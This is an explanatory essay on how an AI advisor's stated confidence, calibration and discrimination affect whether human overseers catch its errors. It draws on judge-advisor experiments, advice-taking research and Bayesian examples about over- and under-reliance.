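# How an AI advisor's stated confidence changes whether human overseers catch its errors

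## What does it mean to catch an AI advisor's error, and how is it measured?

Human oversight of AI means a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Dermatologists check software that classifies skin lesions, prison officials check risk scores, and AI developers pay people to rate their models' answers. The person who checks the answer and has the final say is the overseer. The AI advisor is the AI whose answer or recommendation the overseer sees before deciding. Many AI advisors also give a stated confidence, which is a number, label or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right. This should help overseers decide which answers to check more closely, but it can also make them drop a justified doubt.

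Suppose a fact-checker is marking sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and one sentence gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening. An AI assistant has searched the web, and a note beside the sentence shows that it rated the sentence accurate with 95% confidence. The fact-checker catches the assistant's error by marking the sentence inaccurate anyway. Otherwise, the error goes through with a person's approval.

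Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and some saw an AI assistant's verdict with a label such as "Model Confidence: low (65%)". The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. A stated confidence can therefore be calculated from a model's repeated answers, without asking the model how sure it is.

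Overseers work in two settings that are easy to confuse. In one, they check the AI's own answer to a question, as when a dermatologist looks at a photograph and the software's reading of it. In the other, they rate one AI's output with help from a second AI, the advisor, as when a fact-checker sees a sentence written by the first AI and the advisor's verdict on it. Either the sentence or the verdict can be wrong. The advisor makes an error when it passes a false sentence or flags a true one, and its stated confidence is its confidence in that verdict. Developers use ratings like the fact-checker's to train and test models, so a missed error can end up in the next model's training.

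### What a figure of 95% tells the overseer

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an AI is perfectly calibrated, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right and 5% are wrong. The fact-checker's wrong verdict could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated AI.

Overseers also need discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows three invented AIs that each answer 1,000 questions, get 850 right, and are perfectly calibrated.

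| Confidence pattern | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 85% | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 | 0.74 |
| | 70% | 400 | 280 | 120 | |
| Sharp | 98% | 800 | 784 | 16 | 0.91 |
| | 33% | 200 | 66 | 134 | |

The flat AI's stated confidence is accurate, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help an overseer decide which ones to check. With the middling AI, an overseer who closely checks only the answers given at 70% confidence has to review 400 answers, most of them correct, and still misses 30 errors among the answers given at 95%. Only the sharp AI's stated confidence separates most of its errors into a small group of answers.

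Real systems look more like the middling one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found AUROC values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 across published work on factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding less confident answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. Several of the published values come from older models of the GPT-4 generation, but newer models are not obviously better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured 0.73 for a Claude Sonnet model and 0.68 for a Gemini model, on tasks chosen partly because AI still often fails at them.

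Better calibration does not fix this, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. A developer can relabel every 95% as 88% to match the advisor's actual accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

### Two ways to run the experiment

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists have used since the 1990s to study advice between people. A person answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a version with an AI advisor. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

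An experimenter who records a person's answers before and after the advice can see what the advice changed. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advisor's figure. For yes-or-no questions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists what can happen when the first answer and the advice differ. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the correction or reject it. When the first answer already matches the advice, the experimenter can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

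In the other version, the person sees the question and the AI's answer together and responds once. Experimenters can still measure the accuracy of the final answers and split it by whether the AI was right. If a separate group does the same cases without AI, they can also measure the average effect of the advice, as Jain and colleagues did. But they cannot tell who changed their mind, because a person who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may have thought the same from the start.

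Workplaces usually show the advice before the person decides. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe the usual sequence in public services, in which the system shows its assessment and an official confirms or modifies it. With RisCanvi, a tool that scores prisoners in Catalonia for their risk of reoffending, officials disagreed with the algorithm 3.2% of the time, so they can have caught errors in at most 3.2% of cases. The actual share could be lower, because some of those overrides may have replaced a right score with a wrong one.

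Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation also seems to affect how often they catch its errors. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned student teachers to answer classroom questions before or after seeing an AI recommendation. When the recommendation was misleading, those who answered first gave correct final answers on 53.5% of items, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. The order made no significant difference when the recommendation was correct. In the two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, where participants judged defendants from witness statements, wrong AI assessments also harmed judgments more when participants saw them before making their own. But Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the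 two orders when people predicted re-arrests.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. If answering first helps people catch errors, most of the published figures somewhat overstate how well overseers would do in workplaces where they see the advice first.

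### The catch rate

The catch rate is how often the overseer's final answer is right when the AI is wrong, or P(human right | AI wrong). Its counterpart, P(human right | AI right), is how often the overseer's final answer is right when the AI is also right. Rejecting the AI's wrong answer guarantees a catch on a yes-or-no question, but with more options the overseer can reject it and still be wrong. Yan's participants chose from four teaching plans and four reasons. Under misleading advice, 20.7% of responses from the group that answered first matched neither the experts' answer, which counted as correct, nor the AI's full answer.

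Overall accuracy combines the two probabilities, so it can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right on 850 of 1,000 cases. Working alone, people get 80% of those 850 right, and 40% of the 150 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, the figures are 90% and 20%.

| | AI right (850 cases) | AI wrong (150 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 680 right (80%) | 60 right (40%) | 740 right (74%) |
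| People with advice | 765 right (90%) | 30 right (20%) | 795 right (79.5%) |

Accuracy rises by five and a half points, but the number of errors caught falls from 60 to 30. The advice would look like a success if judged by the last column alone.

The advice prevents 85 mistakes on cases where the AI was right and adds 30 where it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the advice helps overall. It does net harm if missing an AI error is more than 85/30, or about 2.8, times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Missed errors can easily be that much worse when the overseer's job is to stop an AI agent from doing something dangerous.

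Accuracy also gets worse as a warning sign when the AI gets better. If *a* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

overall accuracy = *a* × P(human right | AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(human right | AI wrong).

If the AI is right on 970 of the 1,000 cases and the four percentages stay the same, accuracy rises from 78.8% to 87.9%, even though the number of errors caught still halves, from 12 to 6 out of 30. Catching errors has little effect on overall accuracy here because the AI is wrong in only 3% of cases.

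*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but smaller effect among practising doctors. In the study, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images. In the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, correct answers fell from 569 to 490 after the doctors saw the AI's rating, which lowered the catch rate from 51% to 44%. In the 4,237 cases with right advice, correct answers rose from 2,853 to 2,986, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Any rating between 41 and 60 on the 100-point slider counted as wrong, so some of the lost catches may be doctors who became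 unsure rather than doctors who adopted the AI's answer.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and therefore doing worse on those cases than the overseer would have done alone. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was already wrong before seeing it. By that count, the dermatologists over-relied in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had been wrong before they saw any advice. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 82 cases, about 7% of the 1,115.

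Questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a claim of over-reliance needs an unaided baseline, either the same person's first answer or a separate group that works without AI. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters misjudged 38.5% of the sentences on which the AI was wrong and had low confidence, and got the other 61.5% right. In the 1,000-case example, people with advice miss 120 of the AI's errors, but they would have missed 90 of them alone, so over-reliance accounts for the other 30.

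Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. In 1,384 cases the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they ended up right in only 139 of these, or 10%. Although they rejected so much correct advice, their catch rate still fell. A single score for how much someone trusts the AI would not show this, because the same group can rely on the advice too little in some cases and too much in others.

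The two terms can contradict each other. In the 1,000-case example, people with advice get 795 right, and the AI alone gets 850. Judged by the total, people accepted too few of the AI's answers, but judged by the errors they missed, they accepted too many. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this contradiction to the usual definition and propose separating two things: how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and whether they take it on the right cases.

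They then reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants accepted the AI's answers a little too often, but this barely affected their performance. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting answers on the wrong questions, so telling such people to trust the AI less would hardly help. They need a sign of which answers to doubt. Stated confidence is the obvious candidate, but with an AUROC around 0.7 it can only be a rough guide.

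## How much weight do people give advice when they already have a view?

People who have already formed an opinion usually move only part of the way towards an advisor's. Psychologists have measured how far, mostly with numerical questions and human advisors. Their results are a useful baseline for the effect of an AI's stated confidence, because in most of these experiments people saw only the advisor's answer, with no statement of confidence.

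To calculate the weight of advice, researchers divide how far a person moved by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose someone guesses that a book has 100 pages, hears an advisor's guess of 200, and settles on 137. They moved 37 of the 100 pages toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.37. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1. Researchers exclude cases where the advice matches the first answer, because the formula would divide by zero. They usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which slightly inflates the average.

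Giving advice little weight reduces the harm from bad advice, but also the benefit from good advice. If the book has 100 pages, the person's final estimate is off by 37 pages, but would have been off by 100 if they had adopted the advice. If it has 200 pages, the advice was exactly right, but their estimate is still off by 63.

### How far people move

If a person and an advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, it is best to average their estimates, because some of the errors cancel out. More generally, if the person's errors have variance *P* (the average squared miss) and the advisor's have variance *A*, the best weight of advice is *P*/(*P* + *A*). This is 0.5 when the two are equally good, and 0.75 when the person's variance is three times the advisor's. An overseer whose AI is better at the task should therefore move more than halfway toward the AI's estimate.

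Most people give their own opinion more weight than equally good advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one drawn at random from earlier students' answers, and could revise. They earned a bonus for accurate final answers. These advisors were slightly more accurate than the students on average, yet the mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5, meaning they gave their own estimates more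 weight than the advice.

The advice still helped the students a lot, reducing their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%. The extra gain is small because, by the variance formula, giving equally good advice a weight of 0.27 already reduces the variance of the error by 39%, while an even split reduces it by 50%. For numerical estimates, then, discounting advice does fairly little harm to accuracy.

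Across 346 results from 129 data sets, with 17,296 people in total, people moved an average of 39% of the way towards the advice, a weight of 0.39. The experimenters' description of the advisor made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors described as low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally, and 48% towards those described as experts. A bad description therefore reduced an advisor's influence only slightly compared with a neutral one. The true average weight may be somewhat lower than 0.39, because the pattern of published results suggests that some studies with low weights are missing. Too few of the experiments reported the advisor's confidence for the pooled data to show its effect.

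### Why people favour their own answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but can't see the advisor's. If so, people who know more about a question should find more reasons for their own answer and discount advice more. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students did give advice less weight, 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. In a second experiment, the weight that the more accurate half gave advice fell from 0.33 when the advice was near their own estimate to 0.17 when it was far from it.

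Another explanation is that people overrate themselves. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the two accounts and found that neither fully explained why people discount advice. Removing the cues behind participants' first estimates did not reduce discounting. Participants did overrate their ability relative to their advisors', but this did not account for all of the discounting. They tended to average two other people's estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own they often ignored the other, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both tasks.

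Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people's real reasons matter when they weigh their own answer against advice. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers again beside what looked like another participant's. On one question in the first experiment, the researchers presented the participant's real answer as the advice and an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer. About a quarter of the 99 participants said afterwards that they had noticed. The rest favoured the number they believed was theirs, although any real reasons they had supported the other one. In another of the four experiments, time pressure did not reduce the bias, which makes it less likely that participants were making up new reasons on the spot.

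Trouche and colleagues suggest that people discount advice by default because advisors' interests rarely match their own exactly. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery tested whether such a default could evolve, using simulated populations of 1,000 agents that made estimates, took advice from each other and reproduced according to their accuracy. Even when fewer than 1 in 100 pieces of advice were badly misleading, the agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, about as much as people do. The misleading advice was extreme and the agents couldn't judge its plausibility, so more believable lies would have to be more common to have the same effect. Discounting also evolved among equally able, honest agents when some exaggerated their confidence and others misread it.

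People adjust for an advisor's motives when they know about them. In Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, two advisors produced their advice in exactly the same way, but the instructions described one as always doing its best and warned that the other might sometimes mislead. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave the first advisor's advice a weight of 0.67 and the second's 0.48, though this comparison includes only 15 people. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) has much larger samples of 626 and 555 people. In its first experiment, participants judged recommendations, for example for a credit card, from a stranger, neighbour, friend or partner who would earn a bonus of up to $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants believed the recommendation less as the bonus rose, but the drop was smaller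 when they thought the person recommending it cared about them.

The swapped answers are strong evidence against the idea that people are sensibly weighing the reasons they can remember. People discount advice partly because they overrate themselves. Caution could explain the rest, but nobody has shown that it causes discounting in an ordinary experiment, where the advisor is an anonymous student with nothing to gain. If caution does cause discounting, overseers may discount an AI less than they would a person, since many people probably don't think of software as having interests.

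### Keep the answer or switch

An average weight of 0.37 could mean that everyone moves 37% of the way toward the advice, or that 37 people in 100 adopt it and 63 ignore it. In Yaniv's first experiment, the weight was 0.3 or lower on 58% of trials, 0.7 or higher on 22%, and in between on 20%. In four experiments that Soll and Larrick published in 2009, people chose either their own estimate or the advisor's outright in close to half of cases.

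*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and if they compromise, they then decide how far to move. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of this kind to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied a lot, and in some, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

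When an overseer has to approve or reject something and disagrees with the AI, they can become less sure, but they can't settle on an answer in between. Discounting advice therefore does more harm here than it does with numerical estimates, where a small move toward the advice already brings most of the benefit.

The 1,000-case example from the previous section shows the trade-off. The AI was right on 850 cases, and people working alone got 80% of those right and 40% of the other 150. If these are yes-or-no questions, people and the AI disagree on 230 cases, with the person right on 60 and the AI right on 170. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, without being able to tell when the AI is right.

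| Share of disagreements where people switch | AI errors caught | Corrections accepted | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 740 |
| 37% | 38 | 63 | 781 |
| 50% | 30 | 85 | 795 |
| 100% | 0 | 170 | 850 |

The 50% row matches the results for people with advice in the earlier example. Discounting advice more preserves more catches but loses more corrections, in a fixed ratio. People can improve on that ratio only by switching answers in the right cases, and someone who did so perfectly would get 910 right.

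### Advice from algorithms

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Studies have found both. Either can occur alongside egocentric discounting, because someone may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both. Yaniv describes an early example in which Lim and O'Connor (1995) gave participants a statistical forecast to combine with their own. Participants gave their own forecast about twice as much weight as the statistical one.

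Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the best-known evidence for appreciation, the experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019). They found that the effect came from the first step of their model. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt an estimate outright when it came from an algorithm, and the people who compromised did not account for the effect. This is worrying for oversight, because an overseer who disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question can use its answer only by adopting it.

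Doctors in a realistic task seem much harder to persuade. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections, gave up 14% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because moving to the unsure middle of the scale was enough to lose a right answer, while a correction counted only if they moved past the middle. Their ratings moved further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so they resisted the AI in general and only slightly more when it was wrong.

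### Expertise and self-confidence

More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less. A small study of radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) found a much larger difference. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

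Early-stage residents recommended the right next step 77% of the time when the AI's estimates were reasonable and 45% of the time when the estimates were wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% across all cases with reasonable estimates and 89% with wrong ones. Their odds of adopting the AI's wrong suggestion were about a tenth of the early-stage residents' (an odds ratio of 0.09). Whether the case was benign, intermediate or malignant made no significant difference.

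The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for the reasonable estimates and 1 for the wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. The advanced residents could therefore tell which estimates were wrong, which is better than discounting all of them. Each group had only ten people. None of them judged any case without AI, so the early-stage residents might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

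People who feel sure of their answer also resist an AI's advice, even if they don't know much. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve abstract visual puzzles, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then see an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58). From 1 to 5, this compounds to 0.58⁴, or 0.11, so a person who was completely sure had about a ninth of the odds of someone who was not sure at all. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.45 to 0.75, is well below 1.

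Only 37% of those people's first answers were right, although their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5. The interface showed them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 50% of the time, so they probably turned down many good corrections. Yaniv's students did better in this respect, because those who discounted advice most also knew the most.

### When discounting protects an overseer

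Overseers can favor their own opinion over advice only if they already have one. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who had no chance to form a view before seeing other people's opinions used those opinions largely without bias. This helps when the advice is good, but an overseer who first sees a single wrong AI answer has nothing to compare it with. This may be why the student teachers in Yan's experiment resisted misleading advice better when they had answered first.

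The first opinion also has to be right often enough to be worth keeping. When an overseer and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. In the 1,000-case example, the overseer is right in 60 of the 230 disagreements, or 26%. If the AI improves to 970 right answers and people's percentages stay the same, the overseer is right in only 12 of 206, or 6%. An overseer who kept every first answer would then catch 12 of the AI's wrong answers but reject 194 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 16 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

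## Why does a confident advisor get followed more?

An overseer who disagrees with an AI has to decide whose answer to keep, and the AI's apparent confidence is one of the easiest cues to use. People also judge human advisors this way, taking confidence as a sign of accuracy or knowledge. This habit is called the confidence heuristic.

Thomas and McFadyen first proposed the confidence heuristic in game theory. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain that under this heuristic, people sound more confident when they know more, and listeners believe them more when they sound confident. If both are true and everyone wants the same outcome, the better-informed person's answer wins without anyone having to explain the evidence. The heuristic shouldn't work when a used-car dealer confidently promises that a car will last five more years, because the dealer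 and the buyer want different things.

### Confident people

Pulford and colleagues tested both halves together. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect, like those police make from a witness's description, and couldn't see their partner's. In 16 of the 23 rounds, one partner's composite closely resembled one photograph and the other's resembled none. The partners talked before each made a choice, and their pay depended on both choices.

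In a pilot study, people working alone picked the right photograph 73% of the time with a good composite and 7% with a poor one. Their confidence averaged 71 out of 100 when a good composite led them to the right photograph and 38 when a poor composite led them to a wrong photograph. Confidence was therefore a useful clue to who had the better evidence, and the pairs used it as the heuristic predicts.

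The effect was much larger in a second experiment, with geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, it was about as large over instant messaging as face to face, so typed words are enough to convey confidence. The better-informed partner also tended to suggest an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think going first may itself persuade people. An AI also goes first when it shows its answer before the overseer has formed one.

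In the judge-advisor experiment by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), the advisors were real people who stated whatever confidence they felt. More confident advisors had more influence. According to *Trust is a two way street*, people who trusted their advisor more were also more likely to take the advice, and more confident after using it. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out that in this and similar studies, confident advisors were often also more accurate, so the people who followed them may have been making good use of the information they had.

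Price and Stone (2004) separated confidence from accuracy in three experiments. Students compared two invented financial advisors, who each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One advisor was fairly well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme percentages than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They also thought this advisor knew more and had been right more often, "even when that is not the case", as Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Better advice can't explain this preference, but the preference might be weaker in real decisions, because nobody's money was at stake in the experiments.

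Advisors who benefit from being believed have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisors sell their advice to other participants. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and competition between advisors made them more overconfident.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who think reflectively rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. When an advisor made several predictions, people also saw varied confidence as a sign of expertise. An advisor could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. By that standard, an AI that states 95% confidence in every answer should seem less expert than one that sometimes states 60%.

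### When following confidence is rational

Suppose a fact-checker is 70% sure that a sentence is inaccurate, and an AI rates it accurate with 90% confidence. They reached their views independently, both are calibrated, and half of all sentences of this kind are accurate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then says to multiply the odds:

odds that the sentence is accurate = (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) = 3.86.

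The first bracket is the fact-checker's own odds that the sentence is accurate, and the second is the AI's. Odds of 3.86 to 1 equal a probability of 79%, so the fact-checker should switch. The table shows how the result depends on the AI's confidence and on whether that confidence is justified.

| AI's stated confidence | How often such answers are right | Probability that the sentence is accurate |
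|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |

If the AI states 60% confidence, the fact-checker should keep the original answer, though with less certainty. If the AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the two answers are equally likely to be correct. A fact-checker who took the 90% at face value would still switch, with 79% certainty in the AI's answer. A later section covers experiments that vary whether an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

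With two possible answers and these assumptions, the confidence heuristic of following whoever is more confident is the best rule, provided both are calibrated. However, it still lets the AI's confident errors through. In 100 disagreements like the one in the second row, a fact-checker who follows this rule switches every time and ends up right in 79 cases. In the other 21, the fact-checker gives up the right answer. The catch rate for these cases is zero, even though the fact-checker weighed the evidence correctly.

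To do better, the fact-checker needs additional evidence whose errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose the sentence gives the year a bridge opened, and the fact-checker checks it against a record that is right 95% of the time. If the record contradicts the sentence, the odds that the sentence is accurate fall from 3.86 to 3.86 × (0.05/0.95), or 0.20, and the probability falls from 79% to 17%. The fact-checker now catches the error, although the AI is as confident as before.

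The share of sentences that are accurate to begin with also matters. If it is 80% rather than half, an AI's estimate of 90% adds only a little information. Both the fact-checker's estimate and the AI's already include the starting odds of 4 to 1, so the calculation has to divide by them once to avoid counting them twice. The odds become (0.3/0.7) × 9 / 4, or 0.96, which is a probability of 49%. The fact-checker should now be almost undecided, whereas the same 90% should have changed their mind when half the sentences were accurate.

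People don't seem to combine advice with their own judgment as Bayes' rule predicts. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021), 24 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. They then heard an advisor say "left" or "right", without stating any confidence, and answered again. They tended either to ignore the advice or to accept it outright. They did use their own confidence sensibly when they had to give up a point to get advice, and asked for it about 80% of the time when they were least sure and never when they were most sure. An overseer who consults an AI only when in doubt would get no help with their own confident mistakes.

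### Shared sources and shared mistakes

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the fact-checker and the AI make their mistakes independently. They often don't, because both may have read the same web page. The next table gives the probability that the AI's verdict is right under different kinds of overlap, returning to the case where half of all sentences are accurate. The fact-checker is again 70% sure that the sentence is inaccurate, and the AI is 90% sure of its verdict.

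| What each of them knows | AI says "accurate" | AI says "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 79% | 95% |
| The AI used everything the fact-checker knows, and more | 90% | 90% |
| The fact-checker knows everything the AI used, and more | 30% | 70% |

In the middle row, the fact-checker's opinion adds nothing because the AI already took the same evidence into account when it stated 90%. In the bottom row, the overseer learns nothing from the AI's confidence, for example because the fact-checker has read the page the AI relied on and noticed that it confuses the bridge with an older one on the same site. The right response to a stated 90% therefore ranges from switching with near certainty to ignoring it, depending on where the 90% came from, which the overseer can't work out from the number alone.

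An overseer can also count the same evidence twice when a second AI agrees with the first. If the second AI also rates the sentence accurate with 90% confidence, and its errors are independent of the first AI's, the probability that the sentence is accurate rises from 79% to 97%. If it is a copy of the first AI reading the same search results, the probability stays at 79%. An overseer who treats the copy's verdict as independent will put the probability at 97% instead of 79%.

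Shared mistakes can also distort how much people trust an advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, proposed that people judge advisors partly by whether they agree with answers the person already feels sure of. People could learn how accurate and well calibrated an advisor was, even without being told the right answers, when the advisor's errors were independent of their own. Correlated errors distorted their trust, presumably because an advisor who shares someone's blind spots will keep agreeing with their confident mistakes. Information about an advisor's past accuracy is one remedy, which a later section covers.

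### Confidence that nobody stated

Many AI answers come without stated confidence, but people still form an impression of how confident the AI is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that impression with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on multiple-choice questions the researchers could read off the probability of each answer letter. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

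In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about which answers to doubt did not reach them.

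On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the two models that answered these questions got only about half right. People would probably overestimate the models less on easier questions. The gap in AUROC is stronger evidence, because it depends on how people ranked the answers, not on how high their estimates were overall. All three models are now old, and newer ones may write differently.

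Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Some began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. But longer explanations also raised people's confidence, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a confidence phrase, which is no real difference. Cohen and colleagues also found that adding an explanation to the AI's answers to visual puzzles made people more confident but no more accurate.

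Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence should help, and Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two matched. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subject, and knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to correct it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions.

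People do pick up some differences from the text. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants thought the AI was most confident when its answer was genuine, less confident when it had made the answer up, and least confident when it declined to answer. But they didn't think an AI that sometimes declined was any more confident when it did answer. They apparently didn't infer that a system willing to decline must be surer of the answers it gives, though an overseer might reasonably do so.

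People may also expect an AI to be confident before they read its advice. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments for *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of them, participants watched another person and a machine make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed. The researchers generated both sets of choices the same way, so the machine was no faster or more accurate than the person.

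In the third experiment, the only difference was the label, "person" or "computer algorithm". Participants rated the algorithm's confidence at 57 on average and the person's at 48. The gap narrowed to 63 against 59 when the task was to judge which of two countries had more people, and there was no overall difference when it was to name the emotion on a face. Participants in several experiments also read faster choices as more confident, so a chatbot that answers a hard question in seconds may seem surer than it should, though this is a guess because participants didn't read any chatbot text.

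The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the difference. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still thought the first was more confident (59 versus 55). In another experiment, 52 people made their own choices and then received advice. They changed their answers more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. The researchers didn't ask how confident the advisors seemed, so participants may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was more accurate rather than more confident.

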